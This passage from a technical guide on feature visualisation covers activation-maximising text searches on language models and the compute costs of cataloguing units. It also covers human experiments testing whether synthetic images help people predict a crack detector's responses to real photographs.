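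L(t) = f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log p(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ)

where t is a text of n tokens, f(t) is the unit's activation and p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The second term is the regulariser. A larger λ produces more predictable text, usually with a lower activation.

Because the best λ varies from unit to unit, EPO optimises eight texts at once, each with its own λ. At each step, it makes 32 variants of each text by replacing one token, runs all 256 through the model, and keeps the best one for each λ. It does this 300 times, so one run tests 76,800 variants. Every 30 steps, it discards all but one text and rebuilds the set from that one, which helps it escape poor local optima.

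The experiments used Pythia-12B, an open research model. Neuron 5 in layer 10 responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple". EPO also found combinations that people would almost never write, including "example f.ie.". At an ordinary level of fluency, its texts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection.

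The results depended heavily on the random start. In 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron was also polysemantic, and the "example" label held only for activations above about 5. A neuron in layer 3 was even harder to interpret, because even the texts with the highest activations had no clear common meaning. For random directions in the model, searching 100 million tokens of real text found slightly stronger examples than EPO did when the researchers restricted it to fluent text.

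### Later searches on sparse-autoencoder features

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied these searches to 205 features learned by sparse autoencoders from two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also added two ways to make larger changes to EPO's texts. One periodically prompts GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write new variations. The other keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and uses a second language model to fill in the rest.

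Counting only reasonably fluent outputs, the version that fills in text activated 96.9 per cent of features more strongly than the strongest dataset example did. GPT-4o alone, given the dataset examples and an automatic description of the feature, did so for 17.3 per cent. Sometimes the description was at fault, as with one feature whose description was misleading and which the optimised texts showed mostly responded to the number "1". The method can therefore be used to check labels that came from a small or one-sided set of examples.

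A result can still score highly for an unintended reason. In another task, Graham and colleagues used EPO to change a story so that a model would predict "rash" instead of "sound" as the description of a healthcare plan. EPO inserted references to shingles and fever, which made the medical meaning of "rash" more likely. When models had hidden triggers, the methods mostly failed to recover them.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) designed *ADAPT* to make the search depend less on where it starts. ADAPT first builds several groups of short texts by adding likely tokens and keeping the best results. It then improves the texts using both gradient-guided replacements and replacements to which the language model assigns high probability. Keeping the groups separate stops the search from filling up with near-copies of one text.

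In a test on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of the features and than EPO on 78.6 per cent. Repeated GCG runs from the same starting text also differed, with a median spread equal to 20 per cent of the best dataset example's activation. A user who runs the search only once may mistake a poor local maximum for the feature's meaning, so text searches need several starts, just as image searches do.

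*ContextBench* and *ADAPT* seem to disagree about whether GCG or EPO is better, but they tested the methods differently. EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent of features in *ContextBench*, which counted only outputs within a range of fluency and so excluded most of GCG's. GCG beat EPO on 63.2 per cent in *ADAPT*, which compared raw activations and gave GCG six independent texts to optimise, increasing its chance of finding a high activation.

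The more important disagreement is whether fluency helps people understand a feature. Thompson and colleagues and Graham and colleagues treat fluency as a central aim. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding a fluency penalty to GCG. Stronger penalties lowered the activations, and a moderate one did not significantly change how clearly three raters could see the feature's pattern. For plain GCG, texts with higher activations tended to be clearer (correlation 0.645), even though many of them were gibberish. ADAPT's texts received significantly better ratings than GCG's.

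Fluency may still be useful despite this result. One of the three raters was an author, and all three saw an explanation of the feature and its dataset examples beside the optimised texts. They were judging whether a text matched a known pattern, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Fluent texts are also more likely to resemble what users type, so they may be more useful for finding faults in a service than for naming a feature.

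All three language studies provide benchmark evidence. They examined open models without the instructions, filters and other software that a product adds.

### Cases from systems in service

None of these medical, CLIP or language studies examined a system in service, and none reports that a visualisation changed an operational decision. The CLIP study came closest to influencing such a decision. It found a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism and another that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI warned that such associations would probably persist in applications built on the model. In 2021 it was still deciding whether and how to release large versions of CLIP, and hoped that wider use of its visualisation tools and the released models would inform the decision.

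## Estimating computing cost and staff time

The engineer needs about an hour of computing to catalogue one late layer of the factory's crack detector if her software uses the hardware well, and several days if it doesn't. Either way, she needs most of a working week to read the images. These estimates don't include the time she needs to obtain a verified copy of the detector that provides gradients.

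### The cost formula

The number of arithmetic operations is

C = U × R × S × (F + B)

where U is the number of units, R is the number of restarts (images made for each unit from different random starts), S is the number of optimisation steps per image, and F and B are the operations in one forward and one backward pass. The engineer chooses U, R and S, while the network's architecture largely fixes F and B.

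The number of units to visualise, U, depends on the claim. Following up a suspicion about unit 212 requires only that unit, but a catalogue of the last stage of a ResNet-50 covers 2,048 channels. Each unit in an early layer takes less computation, because neither the forward nor the backward pass has to go beyond that layer.

Restarts matter because different starting points can lead to different peaks. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) made 100 images for each combination of method and planted fault, then kept the ten with the best loss. Their computing cost therefore covered all 100 images, although each reader saw ten.

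The number of optimisation steps varies widely between studies. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, ran 512 steps per image with Lucent's default settings. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports 400 steps for vision transformers, and Zhou and colleagues ran MACO for 1,000. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) used 200 to 3,000, depending on how quickly each filter's optimisation converged.

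A backward pass in training usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the activations. Feature visualisation doesn't need the weight gradients, so its forward and backward passes should take about the same amount of computation. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* supports this with timings from an image classifier, where a forward pass took 7.5 milliseconds and a backward pass to the input took 7.8.

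### Two worked budgets

For the crack detector, suppose that the engineer wants all 2,048 channels, with 10 restarts and 512 steps. A forward pass through a ResNet-50 takes about 8 billion operations (8 GFLOP), and the backward pass takes the same. The total is

2,048 × 10 × 512 × 16 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A graphics processor that sustains 50 trillion operations a second (50 TFLOP/s) would finish in about 56 minutes. That rate is well below the advertised peak of current data-centre hardware, but reaching it still requires efficient code.

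If she then spends one minute on each unit, reading takes 2,048 minutes, or about 34 hours. At assumed rates of $3 an hour for the processor and $60 an hour for her time, the computing costs about $3 and the reading about $2,050.

The second budget is for a large vision transformer with 100,000 sparse-autoencoder features. The assumed computation is 120 GFLOP per forward pass, which is roughly right for ViT-L-16, and the other settings are unchanged. The autoencoder adds little computation per image, since only the feature being maximised has to be computed.

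| | Crack detector | Transformer with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Units or features | 2,048 | 100,000 |
| Images made | 20,480 | 1,000,000 |
| Operations | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Computing time at 50 TFLOP/s | 56 minutes | 28 days |
| Reading time at one minute each | 34 hours | 1,667 hours |

The reading would take one person about 42 weeks at 40 hours a week. It takes about 37 times as long as the computing for the crack detector, but only 2.4 times as long for the transformer, because each of the transformer's optimisation steps takes 15 times as long and its features take no longer to read. Several processors can easily share the 28 days of computing, but the reading is harder to divide among several people because they have to agree on what counts as a clear label.

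### Measured run times

Those computing times are calculated, and measured times are much longer. Görgün and colleagues report 23 to 28 seconds for a MACO image, about 40 seconds for a VITAL image of an output unit, and two to three minutes for a VITAL image of an inner unit. Zhou and colleagues timed three methods on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The last column of the table shows the measured times multiplied by 2,048, which gives the total time for one image of each channel in the crack detector.

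| Method | Study | Measured time per image | Calculated time for 2,048 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | Görgün and colleagues | 23–28 seconds | 13–16 hours |
| VITAL, inner units | Görgün and colleagues | 2–3 minutes | 68–102 hours |
| MACO | Zhou and colleagues | 48 seconds | 27 hours |
| EnergyDPS | Zhou and colleagues | 96 seconds | 55 hours |
| DiffExplainer | Zhou and colleagues | 217 seconds | 123 hours |

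These figures are rough guides because the crack detector differs from most of the networks in the studies. With ten restarts, every figure in the last column is ten times larger. MACO would then take five to seven days at the faster of its two measured speeds, compared with the calculated 56 minutes.

Part of the gap comes from work that the formula leaves out, such as transforming and updating the image. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, a complete optimisation step took 39.1 milliseconds, about two and a half times as long as the forward and backward passes together. Another likely cause is that a single small image leaves most of a large processor idle. The engineer can optimise dozens of images in one batch, because the network in prediction mode processes each image separately.

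Memory limits the batch size. On the H100, MACO used 7.8 gigabytes at its peak, EnergyDPS 14.6 and DiffExplainer 26.5, so the diffusion methods leave less room for large batches. Before committing to a deadline, the engineer should time 20 images on her own hardware and scale the result to the number of images she needs.

Slow code usually affects the schedule more than the bill. At $3 an hour, six days of MACO would cost about $430, still far less than the reading would cost. VITAL is an exception, because ten images for each inner unit would take about 850 hours and cost roughly $2,600.

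### When dataset search is cheaper

A search for dataset examples needs one pass of N photographs through the network, which costs N × F and gives the activations of every unit. The cost of the search therefore hardly depends on how many units the engineer wants to study, whereas the cost of synthetic images rises with every unit. The two are equal when

U × R × S × (F + B) = N × F

and, if B equals F,

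U = N/(2RS).

The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs, which *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) rounds to 1.3 million. With 10 restarts and 512 steps, the break-even point is

1,280,000/(2 × 10 × 512) = 125 units.

F cancels out, so the threshold is 125 units whatever the size of the network. Synthetic images need less computing below that number, and the search needs less above it. For the crack detector, at 50 TFLOP/s, the search would take about three and a half minutes and the synthetic images 56 minutes.

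For the transformer, the search has to compute all 100,000 features at each of 196 patches, which adds about a third to the computation in a forward pass. It would still finish in about 70 minutes, compared with 28 days for the synthetic images.

The break-even point falls from 1,250 units with one restart to about 12 with 100 restarts. If the factory's archive had 50,000 photographs, the point would fall to five units, so the engineer would nearly always find the search cheaper.

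This explains most of the disagreement about which method takes less computing time. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, lists the need to test each neuron on a large image set as a drawback of dataset search. Zhou and colleagues call the search "prohibitively expensive", at 4,252 seconds per sample compared with 48 for MACO. Both descriptions are fair for someone who studies only one unit. But Zhou and colleagues counted a complete scan of ImageNet for every sample, when one scan could have served all their features.

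The rating study used 100 features with four images each. At the measured speeds, generating those 400 images with MACO would take 5.3 hours. A separate scan for each feature would take almost five days, while one scan shared by all 100 would take 71 minutes.

In *Circuit Insights* (2025), one pass of a language model over 24 million tokens took about five hours on an A100, an older data-centre processor, and was shared by all later analyses. Studying 1,000 features individually then took about eight more hours. If that time grows in proportion to the number of features, 100,000 features would take about 800 hours, and the shared pass would be a negligible part of the total.

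The measured break-even point can also differ from the calculated one. With one image per feature and 1,000 steps, the formula gives 640 features for the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, but dividing 4,252 by 48 gives 89. Each MACO step took as long as about 14 of the scan's forward passes, not the two that the formula assumes. The scan handled 32 photographs at a time, which probably explains much of the difference. If the engineer's code had the same inefficiency, her break-even point against ImageNet would be about 17 units rather than 125.

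Computing cost alone shouldn't settle the choice. A search cannot find a pattern that is missing from the archive, and its results take just as long to read. VITAL needs a search anyway to find the reference patches for an inner unit.

### Tuning and failed runs

The formula covers one run with settings that already work. Settings that suit one network often fail on another, and published settings differ accordingly. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* reports a learning rate of 1.0 for two kinds of transformer and 0.1 for the others. For output units, Görgün and colleagues weighted the final block of DenseNet121 by 100 and the final block of ViT-L-32 by 0.1, with most other blocks at 1.

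The engineer might try three learning rates, three smoothing strengths and three crop sizes on 20 units. With ten restarts per unit for each of the 27 combinations, that makes 5,400 images, or about a quarter of the main run. Generating them would take about 15 minutes at the calculated speed. Someone also has to look at 540 sets of images to choose the best combination, which takes nine hours at a minute per set.

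Some runs produce no usable image. Casper and colleagues obtained plain grey images when the optimiser in the off-the-shelf code failed, and for some targets all ten displayed runs had failed. If a fifth of runs fail, the engineer needs 12 or 13 starts to expect ten usable images. If every run on a unit fails for the same reason, such as a zero gradient, more starts won't help, so she should set aside time to investigate those units individually.

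Computing limits can also narrow a study. Denain and Steinhardt made caricatures, images optimised to reproduce a layer's response to a particular photograph. Their detection test used 12,600 images, covering 50 photographs, 36 networks and seven layers. They limited the layers to save computing time, even though the formula gives only about 35 minutes for the whole set at 50 TFLOP/s.

### The cost of readers

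One minute per unit is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the task. Participants in the 2023 experiment by Fel and colleagues completed 57 trials in roughly seven minutes, or about seven seconds each. At that speed, 2,048 units would take just over four hours. But those participants only had to choose between two images, and all the units represented known classes. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), each trial covered one unit and showed 20 images, two to choose between and two blocks of nine for reference, and participants also rated their confidence. The engineer has more to do than either group because she must think of a label, compare it with dataset examples and record her doubts. A minute may well be too short for a polysemantic unit.

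One reader may not be enough, because two people can judge the same images very differently. In the rating study by Zhou and colleagues, one person gave the MACO images an average of 2.77 out of 4 for clarity, and another gave them 1.02. A second reader for the crack detector would add 34 hours of staff time. If the two readers disagreed about a fifth of the units and spent two minutes together on each, that would add another 27 hours of their combined time.

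Specialists cost more and are harder to book. At an assumed $200 an hour, a radiologist would charge about $6,800 to review the images for 2,048 units once. A hospital could ask an engineer to discard failed images first, but the engineer might also discard odd-looking images that a radiologist would recognise.

Software can do some of the work of interpreting the images. Casper and colleagues tried CLIP as a substitute for people because human trials are costly, but people did better. The team also had one model caption the images in a set and ChatGPT summarise the captions. This correctly identified sets that showed cats or children, but missed important details in others. Newer models may be more useful. GPT-5.4's average clarity ratings were within 0.2 points of the human averages for all three methods that Zhou and colleagues compared, though this doesn't show that the model would label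 the images correctly.

In a separate pilot by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 judged that 28 per cent of neurons and 74 per cent of sparse-autoencoder features had clear enough images. If the engineer read only the clear 28 per cent of her 2,048 channels, she would need less than ten hours, but she might skip the unit that responds to batch numbers.

A safer way to save time is to visualise only the units with the largest effect on the output. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, measured the average rise in the target output on validation images and visualised the ten neurons with the largest effect. The engineer could do the same for the crack score and read the visualisations of the top 50 units in under an hour, but she would then have to limit her claim to those 50.

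### Repetition at each release

Retraining the crack detector every three months would mean producing four complete catalogues a year. Even with only one reader and no further tuning, these would take 137 hours of reading and, at the calculated speed, less than four hours of computing.

If each new version starts from the previous weights, she can reduce this work by first checking the old images on the new network, which takes a few seconds at 50 TFLOP/s. She could then make and read new images only for the units whose activations changed most and for a random sample of the others. With 300 changed units and 100 sampled ones, the reading would take just under seven hours. If the supplier starts again from random weights, she has to redo the whole catalogue.

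## Testing whether the images predict responses to real inputs

A catalogue of unit images is worth making only if it helps the engineer predict how the crack detector will respond to photographs from the production line. A computer can check part of this by comparing the activations that a synthetic image and a real photograph produce inside the network. The rest of the check requires people to look at the images and then try to predict the network's response to photographs they have not seen before.

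### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues designed the path-similarity check for the output units of Inception-V1, because each of those units has a known class it should respond to. If a visualisation of the "cat" score shows what the network detects in real cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. A visualisation that reaches a high cat score through quite different units is therefore a poor guide to how the network processes photographs.

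The check compares pairs of inputs at every layer. Two photographs of the same class give a similarity s_same, which is the most one could expect from a good visualisation. Two photographs of different classes give s_diff, the similarity of unrelated inputs. A visualisation and a photograph of the same class give s_vis. The score is then

(s_vis − s_diff)/(s_same − s_diff)

so 0 means that the visualisation is no closer to its own class than an unrelated photograph is, and 1 means that it is as close as another photograph of that class.

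The similarity measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from weakest to strongest activation. For n units it equals 1 − 6ΣD²/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the difference between a unit's two ranks. The table shows the ranks for an invented layer of five units, where 5 is the strongest activation.

| Input | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D | Unit E | Correlation with first cat |
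|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second cat photograph | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cat visualisation | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |

For the visualisation, the squared rank differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The score is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, which means that in this layer the visualisation's correlation is a quarter of the way from the unrelated photograph's 0.1 to the other cat's 0.9.

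Geirhos and colleagues averaged over many such pairs, using ten random classes with ten visualisations each and leaving out photographs that the network misclassified. They sampled the pairs because they estimated that comparing all of them would take about 1,800 years. The scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a cat visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

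The low scores continued past the earliest layers into layers that respond to parts of objects, where a visualisation of a cat and a real cat ought to have something in common. Low scores in the earliest layers alone would be harmless, because a useful picture of a cat might have unusual edges or textures.

Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain why synthetic images fail. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation with photographs from NINCO, a dataset of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object produced more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. However, visualisations may be much further from the training data than NINCO photographs are.

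They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. For the images they tested, that is a reasonable reading of the results in the middle layers. But the experiments with people show that a person can still learn something from the images about which photographs activate a unit. The check also covered only one network and the 2017 method, so VITAL, which matches the activations of real images by design, might score much higher.

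A high score would not justify trust by itself. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass even if the unit responded only to the grass. The score also averages over a whole layer, so if five of 2,048 channels responded to batch numbers, they would change the correlation too little to notice.

The engineer can apply the check to the crack score by treating cracked and clean parts as two classes, but photographs from one fixed camera look much alike, so s_same and s_diff may be close. If they were 0.92 and 0.90, an error of 0.01 in s_vis would move the score by half its range. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01. The engineer should report the raw similarities alongside the score. Unit 212 has no class, so she could use the photographs that activate it most in place of a class and random photographs as the unrelated inputs, and compare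 only the layers before the unit. This extension to inner units is an engineering inference.

### Random starts and extreme activations

An image of unit 212 might depend on the random noise the optimiser started from. To find out, the engineer can make ten images from ten different starts, with identical settings. She switches off any reward for diversity, because it would make the images differ whatever the unit responds to. She then mixes them with ten images from each of nine other units in the same layer, and asks a colleague who doesn't know the units to sort the hundred images into ten piles.

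If a researcher sorts the images of unit 212 by appearance and they all go in one pile, the starting noise matters little. If they form two piles that activate the unit about equally, the unit may respond to two things, and she should look for both among real photographs. A few odd images with low activations probably come from optimisation runs that ended at poor local maxima. She can discard those if she set the cut-off before looking at them. A computer can do a rougher version of this sorting by checking whether two images of the same unit produce more similar activations in the previous layer than images of different units do.

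Stable images can all be wrong in the same way. Ten VITAL runs that use the same one-sided reference photographs will give similar results, and so will ten runs with a generator that cannot produce cracks. The engineer should therefore repeat the sorting with a second method. The whole procedure is engineering inference, and she decides how stable the images must be.

She should also compare the activation of each synthetic image with the highest activation in her archive. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that synthetic images for Inception-V1 nearly always activated a unit about ten times as strongly as the photographs that activated it most. When they stopped the optimisation at the activation level of real photographs, the images had little contrast and showed hardly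 any meaningful features. The readable images for that network therefore activated units more strongly than photographs do.

Repetition may explain part of the excess. The researchers maximised a channel's average over all positions, and a synthetic image can repeat the pattern at every position, while a photograph usually shows it once. The excess also varies between networks. Geirhos and colleagues found a smaller gap in a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial examples, where the best photographs activated some units slightly more than the visualisations did. In the VITAL comparison, the MACO and Fourier images usually produced lower activations than the best photographs.

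Suppose the best archive photograph activates unit 212 to 12 and the synthetic image activates it to 120. The engineer could add the synthetic pattern to a photograph of a clean part, first faintly and in one place, then more strongly and over a larger area. If a faint patch the size of a crack raises the activation to 8, the pattern affects the unit at a size that might occur on the production line. If the activation hardly changes until the pattern covers half the part, the image shows an input that the detector will never receive.

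### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether people can use feature visualisations to predict the activations of intermediate units. In each trial, the participant saw two ordinary photographs, one from the ImageNet images that most activated a channel of Inception-V1 and one from those that least activated it. They also saw reference images for the same channel, usually nine with very high activations and nine with very low ones. The participant chose the photograph they thought had the higher activation, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, then rated their confidence and saw the right answer.

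Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. It covered 45 channels, of which the researchers had picked nine for their clear visualisations and 36 at random. Everyone did the task with synthetic references made by the 2017 method, with real photographs as references and with no references. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic images and 92 per cent with real ones. Without references, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident with real photographs than with synthetic images, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

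To help rule out other explanations, the researchers varied the order of the conditions and gave different participants different photographs. They also inserted trials that anyone paying attention would get right, because one of the two choices was a copy of a reference image. Participants got only two of these 180 trials wrong.

A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images. With a single image of high activation, accuracy was about 64 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for real ones. With the full set of 18, accuracy was 72 per cent for synthetic images and 91 per cent for real ones. Accuracy was higher with real images in all four arrangements tested. The 13 participants without expertise performed about as well as the ten experts, which suggests that the engineer's colleagues could take such a test without special training.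 This may not hold for medical scans, where recognising the picture itself takes expertise.

With the same 18 references, accuracy barely changed between the two experiments for real photographs but fell by ten points for synthetic images. The participants and most of the channels were different, so it isn't clear why. An operator using synthetic images may get less than 82 per cent accuracy.

Picking channels with clear visualisations helped only slightly, so a supplier who shows its best examples may not mislead an operator by much on this point. Results varied a great deal between channels. For one channel, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images and nine did with photographs, while for another the figures were reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few to say much about either channel, but the differences are a reason to keep both kinds of image for important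 units.

The two photographs that participants chose between were real, which might seem to give real references an advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs. The same is true of people at the factory, where the camera takes only real images. A more serious weakness is that participants could choose correctly by matching general appearance, without knowing whether a unit responds to the dog or to the grass around it.

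### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

If synthetic images isolate causes, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claimed, they should have an advantage in showing whether a channel responds to the dog or the grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels over a different part. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it lowered it least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more.

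The researchers recruited participants online and analysed data from 50 people in each of five groups. Each group saw a different kind of reference image, or none, and each person completed 18 main trials. Participants had to pass practice trials, answer obvious questions correctly and spend a minimum time on the task. The two lead researchers also did every trial, to estimate the best that people could do.

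| Reference images | Online participants | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine real photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five real photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Real photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The abstract gives 68 per cent for synthetic images, a difference too small to matter. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Synthetic images therefore helped by seven or eight points, but no more than photographs did. Mixing the two gave no extra benefit, although many researchers recommend looking at both.

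Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Keeping the main object visible and covering the area with less variation in colour and brightness were each right 63 per cent of the time. This explains how people with no reference images could reach 60 per cent. The engineer should compare her own test results with what people achieve without reference images, because 50 per cent may be too low a baseline.

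People who saw synthetic images also agreed with one another less. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.14 among participants given synthetic references, 0.33 among those given real photographs and 0.28 among those given no references. Two engineers who study the same synthetic images may therefore reach different conclusions about what a unit does, even if they are equally accurate overall.

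The task is imprecise because a square may cover two features at once. Some pairs of copies also differed little in activation, which made the choice harder. Accuracy tended to rise with this difference, particularly for channels in one type of branch. The study used only photographs with very high activations, so it did not test the middle of a unit's range.

### Larger, newer and harder cases

Both experiments used Inception-V1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports a much larger version of the two-photograph test on nine networks, from Inception-V1 with 6.8 million weights to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those passed the quality checks.

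The experiment found that larger networks were no easier to read, although their extra units might have reduced the need to pack several features into each. With real photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 per cent for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, did worse than Inception-V1. With synthetic references, accuracy tended to fall as the networks became better classifiers. Training against adversarial examples made the synthetic images of a ResNet-50 significantly more useful, but real photographs were still far more helpful.

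The harder trials are the most relevant to a working system. The researchers replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th and 1st percentiles of a unit's activations. On the two networks they tested this way, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and dropped sharply with real ones. Accuracy with real references fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where they did not test synthetic ones. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

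The researchers considered whether this was unfair, since the references still came from the extreme end and a unit might respond to something different lower down. They found that activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, and took this to mean that the harder photographs belonged to the same kind of behaviour. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a smooth curve can hide a change of subject such as neuron 136's shift from snow to dogs. The result matters to the engineer either way, because most photographs on her production line will fall well below the top one per cent for any given unit.

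### Scoring units without participants

Human trials are too expensive for a whole network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* estimates that testing all of Inception-V1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. The researchers therefore released their data so that others could develop automated scores. In their own first attempts at such scores, they found no reliable relationship between how well people understood a unit and either how concentrated its activation was within an image or how rarely it became active.

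Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel took up the problem in 2024 in *Measuring mechanistic interpretability at scale without humans*, a paper that Geirhos and colleagues cite. One simple way to build an automated score is to let a program do the two-photograph task. A separate model measures how similar two images are, and the program calculates

m(q) = average similarity of q to the high-activation references − average similarity of q to the low-activation references

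for each of the two photographs. It chooses the photograph with the larger m(q), and the unit's score is the share of pairs it gets right. For example, if one photograph has average similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other has 0.5 and 0.5, the program picks the first, because 0.2 is greater than 0.

The engineer could run this on all 2,048 channels, once with synthetic references and once with archive photographs, to see which kind works better for each channel. But a similarity model trained on everyday pictures may rate two grey castings as nearly identical even when only one is cracked. Before using the scores, she should have people do the same trials for about 50 channels and check that the channels they find easy also get high scores. Even then, a low score means only that the references are hard to match with photographs. She shouldn't drop a channel from an audit because of a low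 score, since the channel might still have a large effect on the crack score.

### Replies in defence of the images

Synthetic images gave better results than no images in both tasks, by a wide margin in the first. They therefore contain information about units, which is useful to an outsider who has the weights but none of the training photographs. An operator usually has real inputs from the service itself. If the operator is allowed to keep and search those inputs, the experiments give no reason to expect synthetic images to be a better guide.

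A defender can also say that the experiments tested an old method. All three used versions of the 2017 procedure, although the study of nine networks adjusted the number of steps and the diversity reward for each network. MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS have done better in their own user studies, but those studies compared them with other synthetic images or with no images. No one has yet shown that any of these methods beats well-chosen photographs.

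Most of the evidence against the images comes from overlapping teams. Zimmermann and Brendel worked on all three human experiments and on the path-similarity check. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original two-photograph result online, they were repeating their own group's work. The experiment by Fel and colleagues comes closest to an outside check. It used a very similar task with covered patches and also found little benefit from the older images, but it had no group with real photographs, so it doesn't replicate the main finding.

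One could also argue that prediction is the wrong test for exploratory work. If the engineer only wants ideas to test separately, like those behind the typographic attacks on CLIP, she can accept images that fail these tests. She should still look at the archive photographs first, then use synthetic images to look for patterns the archive may lack.

Dataset examples are also an imperfect standard. They pass the path-similarity check almost by definition, because they are real photographs. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that their theoretical limits also apply to dataset examples, since two units can have the same ten best photographs and respond differently to everything else. Accuracy falls sharply on harder trials, which shows that this is a practical problem too.

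### A test on inputs from the service

The engineer can settle the question for her own detector with a small experiment. Its measure of success comes from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which defines the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

on inputs that were not used to make the explanation. She needs this number for the synthetic images and for dataset examples. The design below is engineering inference that builds on the published experiments.

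She starts by choosing 75 channels at random from the layer that her claim covers. For each channel, she prepares nine synthetic images with high activations and nine with low ones, and the same numbers of archive photographs. She must select them by a fixed rule, such as taking the first nine runs that reach a set activation, because picking the clearest would make the method look better than it is. She records activations before the network replaces negative values with zero. Otherwise, many photographs would tie at zero.

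The test photographs should come from recent production and show different parts from those in the references. The production line takes more than one photograph of each part, and if one were used as a reference and another as a test, people could match the two by a stain or a reflection. Using references from the spring and test photographs from the summer would avoid most of these overlaps.

For every channel, she then draws pairs of test photographs at three levels of difficulty. Some pairs contrast the highest and lowest activations, as Borowski and colleagues did. Others pair a photograph between the 85th and 99th percentiles of activation with one from the middle. The rest are random pairs from normal production, excluding pairs with nearly equal activations. She reports each level separately because success on the extreme pairs would be weak evidence of success on an ordinary shift.

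Twelve colleagues each answer 75 trials, one per channel. They see synthetic images for 25 channels, archive photographs for 25 and no references for 25. She rotates the channels so that four people see each one under each condition, which gives 300 answers per condition. Participants in the covered-patch experiment took about seven seconds per answer with synthetic references. At that rate, the 900 trials take less than two hours of staff time in total. She can use a few extra trials with a copied reference to check whether anyone has stopped paying attention.

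Suppose that people are right 58 per cent of the time with no references, 74 per cent with synthetic images and 81 per cent with archive photographs. The synthetic images then add 16 points and the photographs 23, a difference of seven. If the answers were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on that difference would be about 6.7 points, so it would be barely distinguishable from zero. Answers about the same channel tend to resemble one another, so the true margin is probably wider. An 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 70 per cent accuracy from 80 per cent requires about 290 answers per condition, and distinguishing 75 from 80 requires about 1,090. Each of the three levels of difficulty has only a third of the answers, so the test can detect only large differences within a level.

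If her claim is about unit 212 alone, she needs many pairs of photographs for that unit and a separate group of people for each condition, because someone who has studied the archive photographs would still remember them when seeing the synthetic images.

To test her worry about batch numbers, she can also add trials with covered patches. One copy of a photograph hides the crack and the other hides the batch number, and colleagues predict which copy will activate the unit more. She should fill the hidden area with texture from the surrounding metal, because a plain square has sharp edges that might activate a crack unit. If the synthetic images lead most colleagues to expect that hiding the number will make no difference, but the activation falls by half, the images misrepresent the unit.

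## Testing whether the images reveal known faults

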